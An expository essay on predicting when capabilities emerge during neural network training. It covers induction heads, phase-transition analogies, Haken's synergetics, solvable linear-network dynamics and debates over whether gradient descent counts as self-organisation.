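# Predicting when capabilities emerge during neural network training

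## Training, capabilities and what there is to predict

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that adjusts them. The builders of a large language model, a network that produces text, choose its structure, its data and the training procedure, but they do not write down how it should add two numbers or continue a pattern. Such abilities appear during training, and some appear quickly after a long period in which the model fails the relevant test. A capability is a task that a model performs reliably, judged by a stated test, and its point of emergence is the first training step at which the model passes that test.

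Whether a theory can predict such gains before they happen is an open question, and it matters for safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that if a little more training can add a dangerous ability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

### How training works

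The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means the network typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

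Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text and works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Then it moves all the parameters a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss on the batch and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule has no term for arithmetic or grammar. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it should reach the desired result.

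Researchers study training through checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved along the way. Pythia, a family of openly published models, exists largely for this purpose. It has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from the random start to 300 billion tokens, according to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026). The spacing between checkpoints limits which events researchers can date. OLMo, another open family, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and by the first one the model has already been trained on 4 billion tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did not use OLMo because the event they wanted to date had probably already happened by then.

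A training run also depends on its random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator and so fixes the initial parameters and usually the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different networks, so only the properties they share can be attributed to the recipe rather than the seed.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model writes whole answers, and the update makes the rewarded ones more probable. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model is rewarded only if its final answer is verified as correct, for instance because a sum is right or a program passes its tests. RLVR therefore does not separately score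 the reasoning that leads to the answer, whereas pretraining scores the prediction of every token.

### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector $q$ for the current position and a key vector $k$ for each position it can draw on, compares them, and turns the matches into weights:

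$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one; $d$ is the length of the vectors. The head then copies information from position $s$ to position $t$ in proportion to $a_{t,s}$. A circuit is a set of such components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

The best-studied circuit is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the text contains the tokens A B, and later A again. At each position, a head in an early layer records the token just before it, so the position of B is marked "preceded by A". At the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, produces a query that matches this mark. It attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. This works whatever A and B are, so the standard test uses a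 random sequence of tokens that appears twice.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked the circuit during the training of 34 transformers. They measured how much a model benefits from a longer context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the typical probability of the right token by about 1.5. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Single-layer models never showed the rise, as expected if it requires two heads in sequence.

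Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, which performs the function of the first head. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. Removing induction heads from small trained models eliminated much of the gain. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mostly correlational, and some of those runs had only 15 checkpoints.

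The random seed affects which heads become induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared three runs of a baseline network with 144 heads. Across the runs, twelve different heads passed the threshold for an induction head, and none did so in more than one run. The heads are interchangeable before training, so chance determines which of them take on the role. A theory therefore cannot predict which head will become an induction head, but it may still predict when one will.

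### Two senses of emergence

The oldest sense of "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems and describes wholes that are hard to explain from their parts. CSET observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent by that standard, so the word barely helps to distinguish one ability from another.

The word became famous in AI in a narrower sense. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), and its definition is still used, for example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Suddenness isn't part of the definition, though Wei and colleagues plainly meant it. They contrasted emergent abilities with the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow, along fitted curves known as scaling laws.

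Wei and colleagues' leading example is a test of short arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about $2 \cdot 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, which corresponds to 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, jumped only at $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, and they suggest better data and architecture as possible reasons. They concede that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual gains, which later became the subject of a separate dispute.

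Every point on these curves is a separate model at the end of its training. Emergence during a single run instead concerns one network at successive moments, with each state developing from the one before. Abrupt emergence in one sense does not imply it in the other. The induction circuit forms abruptly within a run, but it forms in models of every size with more than one layer, so above that minimum it is hardly emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues. Conversely, the jump at 13 billion parameters does not show whether that model learned addition suddenly or over most of its training. The prediction problem here concerns emergence during a single run.

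Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a notation that covers both cases. For a series of models $M_s$ the measured ability is

$$A_s = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,m(M_s, x, y)\,],$$

the average score $m$ over questions $x$ with answers $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The index $s$ may be model size or training time. The questions and the scoring rule belong to the definition as much as the models do, and a claim of emergence that leaves any of them unstated is incomplete.

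### Phase transitions and order parameters

Writers on sudden gains often borrow the term "phase transition" from physics, where it means a qualitative change of state at a threshold. Iron undergoes one at about 770 °C, its Curie temperature $T_c$. In a simplified picture, each atom is a small magnet that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, and heat disturbs this alignment. The average over all atoms is the magnetisation, $m$. Above $T_c$, the ups and downs cancel and $m$ is zero. Below it, most atoms point the same way, so $m$ is not zero. Magnetisation therefore serves as an order parameter, a single number that summarises the collective state of many parts and changes when order forms.

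The simplest theory lets each atom respond to the average of all the others, which gives the equation $m = \tanh(T_c\, m / T)$, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Above $T_c$ its only solution is $m = 0$. Just below, a new pair appears, $m \approx \pm\sqrt{3(1 - T/T_c)}$. The order parameter grows continuously from zero, which makes the transition second-order. In a first-order transition it jumps. Iron can do that too: hold it below $T_c$ in an external magnetic field, reverse the field slowly, and the favoured state switches from up to down all at once. (In practice the old state tends to persist for a while, and the jump comes late.)

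The threshold is truly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many atoms. A small cluster has a rounded curve, which bends more sharply as the cluster grows. Zhao's definition of emergence likewise requires a sharp change only in the limiting curve, so every finite model may change smoothly.

An S-shaped learning curve is much weaker evidence than this. Take a capability that needs two components with strengths $a$ and $b$ and works in proportion to their product $w = ab$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$. Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $b(1 - ab)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(1 - ab)$, so each grows slowly while the other is small. If they start equal, then

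$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(1 - w),$$

whose solution is the classic S-curve. From a start of $w = 0.0001$ the product takes 4.6 units of time to reach one half, and only 2.2 units to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. On a graph that is a long failure followed by a sudden success. But the system has two parts, and $w = 1$ was the best solution all along, so no threshold was crossed at which a different state became the favoured one.

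The literature uses "phase transition" loosely. Aoyama and colleagues use it interchangeably with "emergence" and "phase change". Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift, abrupt or not. They also report experiments in which many heads became induction heads gradually and only their combined effect looked sharp. A strict claim of a phase transition needs an order parameter, a threshold that appears as some condition varies, and ideally a transition that sharpens as the system grows. Finding the order parameter may be the easier part. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a small transformer whose behaviour reduces to 19 summary numbers and found that three of them make up the induction head. Training with only those three free to change gave almost the same learning curve.

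### What a theory might predict

A theory of emergence during training could predict four things: whether a capability will appear, in what order capabilities appear, when each appears, and how abruptly. It could be right about one of these and wrong about another, or make no prediction about it. Induction heads illustrate all four, mostly through the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, who trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens each.

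Whether the heads formed depended on the data and the setup. They never formed with a context of 16 tokens or fewer. In artificial languages, models that formed the heads were separated fairly cleanly from those that did not by how often and how reliably pairs of adjacent tokens recurred.

Predicting the order in which capabilities emerge is less demanding than predicting when each one emerges, and a theory may get the order right while getting every date wrong. Aoyama and colleagues describe an experiment by Edelman and colleagues in which models learned sequences of symbols with changing statistics. The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had occurred, and finally on which symbols tended to follow which. This last stage requires induction heads.

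For the date itself there is a formula. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, the heads begin to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

updates, whatever the size of the model. A batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens gives roughly 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. A batch of 512 such sequences gives about 780 updates but 407 million tokens, so "earlier" and "later" mean little until one names the unit. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, over models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and repeat runs with other seeds moved the dates little. The constants come from a regression on finished runs, however, and no theory supplies them. The date also depends on the test. Aoyama and colleagues mark the moment when a head's score on the repeated-sequence test starts to climb, and the model's accuracy at completing the pattern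 improves somewhat later.

How abruptly the heads formed and when they formed had partly separate causes. Raising the share of text passages with repeated token pairs made the heads form more abruptly but did not significantly change when they formed. Changing the batch size shifted the timing without significantly changing the abruptness.

It also matters whether a prediction was made before the event. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour are retrospective, meaning that researchers analyse the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then measure it in checkpoints saved during training.

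There are three competing positions on how to deal with sudden gains. Some researchers see training as self-organisation, in which interactions among a system's parts produce large-scale order without a plan that specifies it, and hold that a theory of such order can therefore predict capabilities. Advocates of design want engineers to produce capabilities deliberately, using a scientific understanding of what forms inside a model. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, argues for this kind of understanding by analogy with the steam engine and its early disasters. Defenders of black-box optimisation reply that developers can adjust data, computing power and objective, measure the results, and do without a theory of the model's internals.

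## The view that capabilities arise by self-organisation

Everyone in this dispute agrees that a network's builders do not design its circuits. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, attributes the network's abilities to cooperation among these simple parts and compares those abilities with emergent properties in physics, chemistry and biology.

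A laser contains too many atoms to follow one by one, but near the point where its light becomes orderly, physicists can use a single number to describe what nearly all of them are doing. If training works the same way, a researcher who found the right numbers and the equations for how they change could calculate when a capability will appear.

That argument claims both that order in a network forms through interactions among its parts and that such order is predictable, but the first claim could be true without the second. Havlík accepts that the interactions matter but thinks it practically impossible to predict when a network will reach a given ability. He cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ had the same effect as redrawing all the initial weights. Such sensitivity would make individual weights impossible to forecast, but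 it would not necessarily prevent forecasts of when a capability will emerge, because induction heads form at nearly the same time in different runs even though they appear in different places.

### Ashby's machines and Haken's laser

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a paper on "self-organizing" systems in 1947, the first sustained use of the word in print according to the research notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby started from machines that follow fixed rules and settle down. In a passage reproduced on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he argues that settling is already a kind of selection, because the machine ends in only a few of its possible states. Gradient descent roughly fits this description. The state is the list of parameters, the rule is the update, and the run drifts towards places where the gradient is close to zero.

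In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) nevertheless denied that a machine can reorganise itself. Ashby used "organisation" to mean the rule that takes each state to the next. If this rule seems to change with the state, both versions are parts of a larger rule that has not changed. If an outside input changes the rule, the machine did not reorganise itself.

*More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes Ashby's distinction between two kinds of change. In the first, which Ashby found "perfectly straightforward", separate parts join up. In the second, a machine goes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. It can do this only if it is coupled to a second machine, and it then organises itself only as part of the larger whole. Training involves both kinds of change, since attention heads link up into circuits and predictions go from bad to good. On Ashby's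 terms, the self-organising system would have to include the data and the update rule as well as the network.

Hermann Haken, a physicist at Stuttgart, developed a mathematical theory of self-organisation called synergetics. In *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, Haken (2017) defines self-organisation as the acquisition of structure without specific interference from outside, such as that of a sculptor. His main example in *Synergetics* (1980) is the laser, in which atoms are excited by pumped-in energy and emit light. When the pumping is weak, the light is a jumble of unrelated waves, like that of a lamp. Above a critical pump strength, the light suddenly becomes one regular wave.

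The pump strength is the control parameter, a quantity set from outside the system. At its critical value the disordered state becomes unstable, so small disturbances grow instead of dying away. Many possible waves compete until one dominates, and the amplitude of that wave is the order parameter. The wave then governs when the atoms emit, which Haken calls the slaving principle, and their emissions sustain the wave.

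Two equations are enough to show how one variable comes to govern the others. Let $\xi$ be the strength of the collective pattern and $q$ any one of the many remaining variables:

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = \varepsilon\,\xi - \xi q, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -\gamma\, q + \xi^2$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the control parameter is past its threshold, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which $q$ would die out if left alone. Suppose $\gamma$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, say 1 against 0.01. Then $\xi$ needs about 100 units of time to change appreciably and $q$ needs about one, so at every moment $q$ has already settled at $\xi^2/\gamma$. Putting that value into the equation for $\xi$ gives

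$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = \varepsilon\,\xi - \frac{\xi^3}{\gamma}.$$

The variable $q$ has dropped out. A million variables like it would drop out in the same way, leaving one equation to describe the system. $\xi$ shrinks to zero below the threshold and grows to $\pm\sqrt{\varepsilon\gamma}$ above it, following the same square-root law as the magnetisation in the simplest theory of a magnet. The sign is random, like the direction in which the swimmers end up circling in Haken's example of a crowded pool.

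Haken's theory also says that random fluctuations get larger close to the threshold, because the pull back towards the old state weakens. Haken treats these critical fluctuations as precursors of the change. A similar precursor in neural networks would be useful for predicting new capabilities.

### The two-layer linear network

The analogy with training goes roughly like this:

| Element of Haken's theory | In a laser | In training |
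|---|---|---|
| Parts | Atoms | Weights |
| Control parameter | Pump strength | Strength of a regularity in the data, compared with whatever opposes learning it |
| Unstable old state | Disordered light | Small random weights |
| Chance disturbance | Stray emission | Random seed |
| Order parameter | Amplitude of the winning wave | How much of the regularity the network reproduces |
| Slaving | Atoms emit in step | Weights line up with the regularity |

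In one case, mathematics can replace the analogy. In 2013, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations that describe training for a network with two layers of weights and no non-linear function between them. The network turns an input $x$ into the output $W_2 W_1 x$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights. Suppose the inputs stand for animals and the outputs for their properties. A strong regularity in the data might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate canaries from robins.

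Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally. Then all that matters about the data is a table $C$ of correlations between inputs and outputs, and any such table splits into independent modes:

$$C = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each mode pairs an input pattern $v_i$ with an output pattern $u_i$, and $s_i$ is its strength. With squared error as the loss and very small steps, gradient descent becomes

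$$\tau \frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}(C - W_2W_1), \qquad \tau \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (C - W_2W_1)W_1^{\top},$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The layers interact, because each one's rate of change contains the other's weights.

Now let the initial weights line up with the modes, so that every mode has its own route through the hidden layer. Let $c$ be the strength of the route from input to hidden layer and $d$ the strength from hidden layer to output. For each mode the matrix equations shrink to

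$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c(s - cd).$$

With $s = 1$ these are the equations of the earlier example of a capability that needs two components. If $c$ and $d$ start equal, their product $a = cd$, the amount of the mode that the network has learned, again follows an S-curve:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}},$$

with $a_0$ the starting value. Setting $a = s/2$ gives the time at which the mode is half learned:

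$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

Starting from $a_0 = 0.001$, a mode of strength 1 reaches half its final strength after about $3.5\tau$, a mode of strength 0.5 after $6.2\tau$ and a mode of strength 0.25 after $11\tau$. The network learns to tell birds from fish before it learns to tell canaries from robins.

The plateaus come from the factor $a$ on the right-hand side. While $a$ is tiny it grows exponentially, doubling every $0.35\tau$ for the strongest mode, but starting from 0.001, only the last few doublings visibly change the loss. Starting from still smaller weights lengthens the wait before each climb but not the climb itself. From $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, the modes of strength 1 and 0.5 reach half strength at $6.9\tau$ and $13.1\tau$, while their climbs from 10 to 90 per cent still take $2.2\tau$ and $4.4\tau$. In a network with just these two modes, the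 loss starts at 0.625, falls to about 0.12 as the network learns the stronger mode, stays there for a while and then falls to zero. At $9.5\tau$, in the middle of that second plateau, the weaker mode has reached less than 3 per cent of its final strength.

In this setting, a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights, but if the data contain five modes, five numbers describe what it has learned. Each number follows its own equation, and the strengths $s_i$ can be calculated from the data before training starts. We can therefore predict which modes the network will learn, in what order, when and how abruptly.

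A real threshold appears with one addition. Developers often use weight decay, a steady pull of every weight towards zero. At strength $\lambda$ it changes the equation to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - \lambda - a).$$

A mode forms only if its strength $s$ exceeds $\lambda$. It then settles at $a = s - \lambda$, with $c$ and $d$ both at $\pm\sqrt{s-\lambda}$. The transition is therefore second-order, and $s - \lambda$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$.

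But neither $s$ nor $\lambda$ increases during this run. The network starts past the threshold, in an unstable state, and the waiting time depends on how close to zero it began. Critical fluctuations therefore need not precede the jump. The available warning is the small, exponentially growing $a$, which a researcher can measure only after working out which combination of weights to look at.

### Which assumptions fail in real networks

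Linearity is the most obvious obstacle. Havlík makes the standard point that stacked linear layers are equivalent to a single one, so extra depth doesn't expand what a linear network can compute. Such a network could never compare tokens in the way an induction circuit requires.

Small random initial weights are not aligned with the modes, but the strongest modes grow fastest and bring the weights roughly into alignment. Large initial weights remove the long plateau. Real training runs also take finite, noisy steps, and common optimisers divide each gradient by a measure of its recent size, which makes the weights change faster where the simple theory predicts a plateau.

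Haken's slaving principle holds only in part, even in the linear network. It requires the other variables to be strongly damped, so that their earlier values stop mattering and they follow the order parameter. Without weight decay, the equations for $c$ and $d$ keep $c^2 - d^2$ constant, so any initial imbalance between the layers persists throughout training. The weights appear to follow a few numbers mainly because everything else started small. Weight decay adds the missing damping, at a rate proportional to $\lambda$.

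For prediction, the most damaging assumption is probably that the modes are independent. The later head of an induction circuit is useless until the earlier one has formed, so the "strength" of the regularity depends on what the network has already learned. Most capabilities also have no known equivalent of $s$. One can compute the correlation between animals and their properties, but nobody knows the corresponding number for three-digit addition in a trillion tokens of web text, and it may not exist as a single number.

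### Order parameters in networks that are not linear

Part of this picture also holds for nonlinear networks. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) analyses two-layer networks with a method physicists use for magnets, treating each neuron as responding to an average of the others. Its order parameter is the overlap between the network's output and the function it should learn. The overlap is zero while the data's signal is too weak to overcome a prior preference for weights with no particular direction, and becomes non-zero past a threshold. Neurons that happen to point towards the target then receive disproportionately large updates, so a small initial advantage grows. This resembles Haken's competition quite closely. However, the threshold belongs to a probability distribution over finished weights, as in singular learning theory, so it does not correspond to a particular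 training step.

*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) studied neuron activity in a three-layer network as it learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9. It counts neurons as linked when their activity correlates above a fixed level. Organisation was weak before training, but patterns specific to each digit appeared early and hardly changed for the rest of training. The paper compares this to percolation, in which scattered links abruptly join into one connected cluster. The comparison is suggestive, but the labels sort the images into ten classes, and neurons that respond to the same class will correlate whether or not they influence one another.

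Neurons also differ from atoms in a basic way. In a simple magnet, every atom is equivalent to every other, so it makes sense to ask whether two of them are aligned. *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026) points out that no such symmetry relates the neurons of a network processing a given set of data, and therefore uses a different kind of order parameter.

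According to Haken, an order parameter must refer to the whole system and change slowly compared with the parts. Changing it must change the parts, but changing one part must have almost no effect on it. Haken also warns that the concept is seductive because it seems so general. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Their statistics of word length and vocabulary changed together at a point early in training, when fragments gave way to words, but the loss curve did not show the change. They propose word coherence as the order parameter, and Haken's warning applies here. Word coherence summarises the output, but that does not establish that the weights follow it, and results from a model of one size cannot show whether the transition sharpens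 as the system grows.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) provides better evidence for prediction. It studies sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a language model's internal vectors into combinations of a few directions, called atoms, drawn from a long list. Researchers hope that each atom will stand for something recognisable. In the paper's theory, the old symmetric state becomes unstable along many directions at once, so the atoms acquire their identities together. The outcome should therefore be settled early, and it was. The study scored atoms by how consistently they responded to one part of speech. Those in the top tenth after 5 per cent of training ended at 0.82 and those in the bottom tenth at 0.47, against 0.22 for chance. The paper also reports that visible order can lag the underlying instability by orders of magnitude. These results help predict which atoms in a tool for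 inspecting models will become interpretable, but not when the model itself will acquire a capability.

### Learning mechanics

The most ambitious programme for a predictive theory is the one that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call learning mechanics in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. It can be described almost without the term self-organisation. The name is an analogy with the branches of physics that derive motion from forces. In training, the parameters move and the gradients act as the forces. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and training example, so the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the process rather than hidden information.

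They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is forming:

- Some simplified cases can be solved exactly, deep linear networks among them. These serve the same purpose as the hydrogen atom in quantum mechanics.
- Networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width or depth, much as a gas becomes simpler when physicists treat its particles as infinitely many.
- Simple empirical laws hold for aggregate quantities. Scaling laws are the best-known case, and Simon and colleagues put them beside Kepler's laws of planetary motion.
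- Theorists can separate out the effects of many hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. One practical result is that settings tuned on a small model can carry over to a large one.
- Different networks trained on different tasks show common behaviour, which suggests that there is something general to explain.

The finished theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it starts from the training procedure itself and eventually explains any assumption made along the way. "Comprehensive" covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in one picture, though at a coarse resolution. "Useful" includes less trial and error over hyperparameters, tools for designing datasets and firmer foundations for safety work. "Humble" means stating where the theory breaks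 down, and Simon and colleagues expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. (They also reply to those who think theory unimportant.)

No current result meets all of these standards. The linear network is fundamental and mathematical, but it does not describe language models. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts when induction heads begin to form in real transformers, but it is a regression and has not been derived mathematically.

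Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse, average quantities, and the loss is the obvious one. But when induction heads formed, greatly changing what the model could do, the loss curve showed only a small bump. A theory could forecast the loss to three decimal places without predicting this change. Even complete success with scaling laws would therefore not be enough to predict capabilities. The theory would also need coarse variables that correspond to particular abilities.

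### The demand for new internal descriptions

That is close to what Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require before they will use the word "emergence". Their main example is a fluid, which can be described molecule by molecule or by a few bulk quantities that predict its behaviour without further reference to molecules. The bulk description is a coarse-graining, and a property is emergent when such a description becomes possible. Suddenness is not part of this definition. On three-digit addition, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 8 per cent and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count such a jump as evidence of emergence until someone shows what changed inside the model.

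They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new organisation that appears as parts are added, a rapid change such as a phase transition, compressed internal representations that the model uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task in another. They find one case fairly persuasive. In unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image-processing network, the statistics of the weights changed from an exponential to a scale-free form at the same point as a peak in the loss.

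The linear network does well by this standard, because its mode strengths follow their own equation, which doesn't refer to individual weights. The small transformer whose behaviour reduces to 19 numbers, three of them for the induction head, is also a good candidate. No comparable reduction exists for addition or multi-step reasoning in a large model.

Krakauer and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the analogy with lasers and magnets. In physics, they argue, complex order comes out of simple, nearly identical parts, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Organisms, economies and language models show "knowledge-in" emergence, because they take in large amounts of structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every component of a language model individually to fit a vast body of text, so no structure obviously arises on its own. Developers train the model towards a target,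 unlike a quartz crystal, which turns pressure into voltage without ever having been selected to do so.

### Whether gradient descent counts as self-organisation

A definition from biology sharpens the objection. Risi's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling* quotes Camazine and colleagues, who define a self-organised pattern as one that arises solely from interactions among lower-level components. The components must follow rules that use only local information, and nothing external may impose the pattern. Ants linking up to form a bridge are an example. On this basis, Risi contrasts biological brains, which grow, with artificial networks, which people build and then tune with an external optimisation algorithm.

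Gradient descent fails the locality test. In the linear network, the update to $W_1$ contains $C - W_2W_1$, the error of the entire network. In deep networks generally, the correction to an early weight depends on every later layer and on the loss. Networks can learn without violating locality, however. The University of Göttingen's *Artificial neurons organize themselves* (2025) reports artificial neurons that learn from information in their immediate surroundings.

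Defenders of the label reply that the objective does not determine the network's internal structure. The loss for next-token prediction contains no term for an induction circuit, and in three runs of the same recipe, twelve different heads became induction heads, each in only one run. In the linear network, multiplying $W_1$ by any invertible matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse changes neither the outputs nor the loss. The loss therefore fixes only the product $W_2W_1$, and the starting weights and training dynamics determine how that product is split between the two layers.

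The reply is right about arrangement but much weaker about function. In the linear network, every mode ends at $a = s$, a value that comes from the data. *Applications of synergetics in psychology* stresses that the outside influence in a synergetic system is unspecific, typically a supply of energy. Pumping one of Haken's lasers harder adds power without directing any particular atom, whereas a gradient gives every weight its own correction, computed from the text. Two qualified terms describe training better than "self-organisation" alone. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) discusses guided self-organisation, in which someone steers a system's own dynamics towards a desired configuration, and *On the Nature of Functional Differentiation* treats self-organisation with constraints as a separate kind.

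Measurement should be able to replace some of this argument. *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors* (Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, 2004) defines a system's complexity as the least information about its past needed to predict its future as well as possible. A system has organised if its complexity rises, and self-organised if some of the rise is not due to outside agents. Shalizi and colleagues tested the idea on grids of cells that change colour by local rules. The measured complexity rose from random beginnings and was highest for the rule that produced spiral waves, which agrees with intuition. Those grids had no outside input, whereas neural networks learn from training data, which are structured input. For systems with structured input, Shalizi and colleagues say they have no way to determine how much of the rise the input caused. They suggest replacing the input with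 statistically similar noise to see how much of the organisation remains.

Experiments on networks already come close to this test, and the answer depends on which structure is examined. Physicists at LMU Munich derived a theory in which a network with evenly distributed weights is unstable, so training produces periodic channels in the weights regardless of the training data. They found these channels in numerical experiments on several datasets. Because the data do not supply this structure, it can reasonably be called self-organisation, which Krakauer and colleagues did not see in such networks. The channels affect how well the network can perform, but they do not correspond to any particular ability.

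Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) report a different case in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. Engineers usually build image networks from small filters that scan the whole picture. Fully connected networks have no such design, but the ones in this study developed localised filters on their own, matching those of a purpose-built network. Local structure in the images beyond simple correlations triggered this, and noise with the same simple correlations would lack that structure. Induction heads also appear to depend on the data, since they form only when it contains enough repeated pairs of tokens. Much of the order in the structures most closely tied to capabilities therefore comes from the data, and a theory has to include the data to predict them.

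Calling a system self-organising establishes little about it, because the label depends on how the system is described. Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, argue that any dynamical system can count as self-organising if an observer chooses the description to suit. In their example, a system has four states with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, which then change to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy, the usual measure of disorder, rises from 1.72 to 1.97 bits. If we group the first two states together and the last two together, entropy instead falls from 1 to 0.97 bits. The same change therefore counts as disorganisation in the fine description and as organisation in the coarse one. Gershenson and Heylighen think it more sensible to ask when describing a system as self-organising is useful.

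Describing the linear network's training as self-organisation does not change its equations, including the formula for $t_{1/2}$. The idea has some use as a guide to what to look for, such as unstable states, competing patterns and a few collective variables. It can also mislead, because by Haken's own account systems with quite different mechanisms show the same large-scale behaviour. A match between a training curve and one from a physical system therefore reveals little about the mechanism inside the network.

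Self-organisation does not imply predictability either. Haken notes that even systems with a few order parameters can behave chaotically. Risi goes further and describes self-organising systems as unpredictable in general. For some simple grids of cells, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them, even though their rules are fully known. Simon and colleagues emphasise that we know the update rule of gradient descent exactly, but this therefore does not guarantee that we can predict the result without running the training. We can for the linear network because its modes do not interact and their strengths are known in advance. A theory of capabilities would need some substitute for both properties.

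## The argument for producing capabilities by design

A developer who could calculate what each training recipe will produce could also choose the recipe with the best result. Advocates of design care mainly about this choice. They want to pick a capability or circuit first and then arrange training so that it forms. This may be easier than general prediction, because a developer needs only one reliable recipe and does not have to know what the others would produce.

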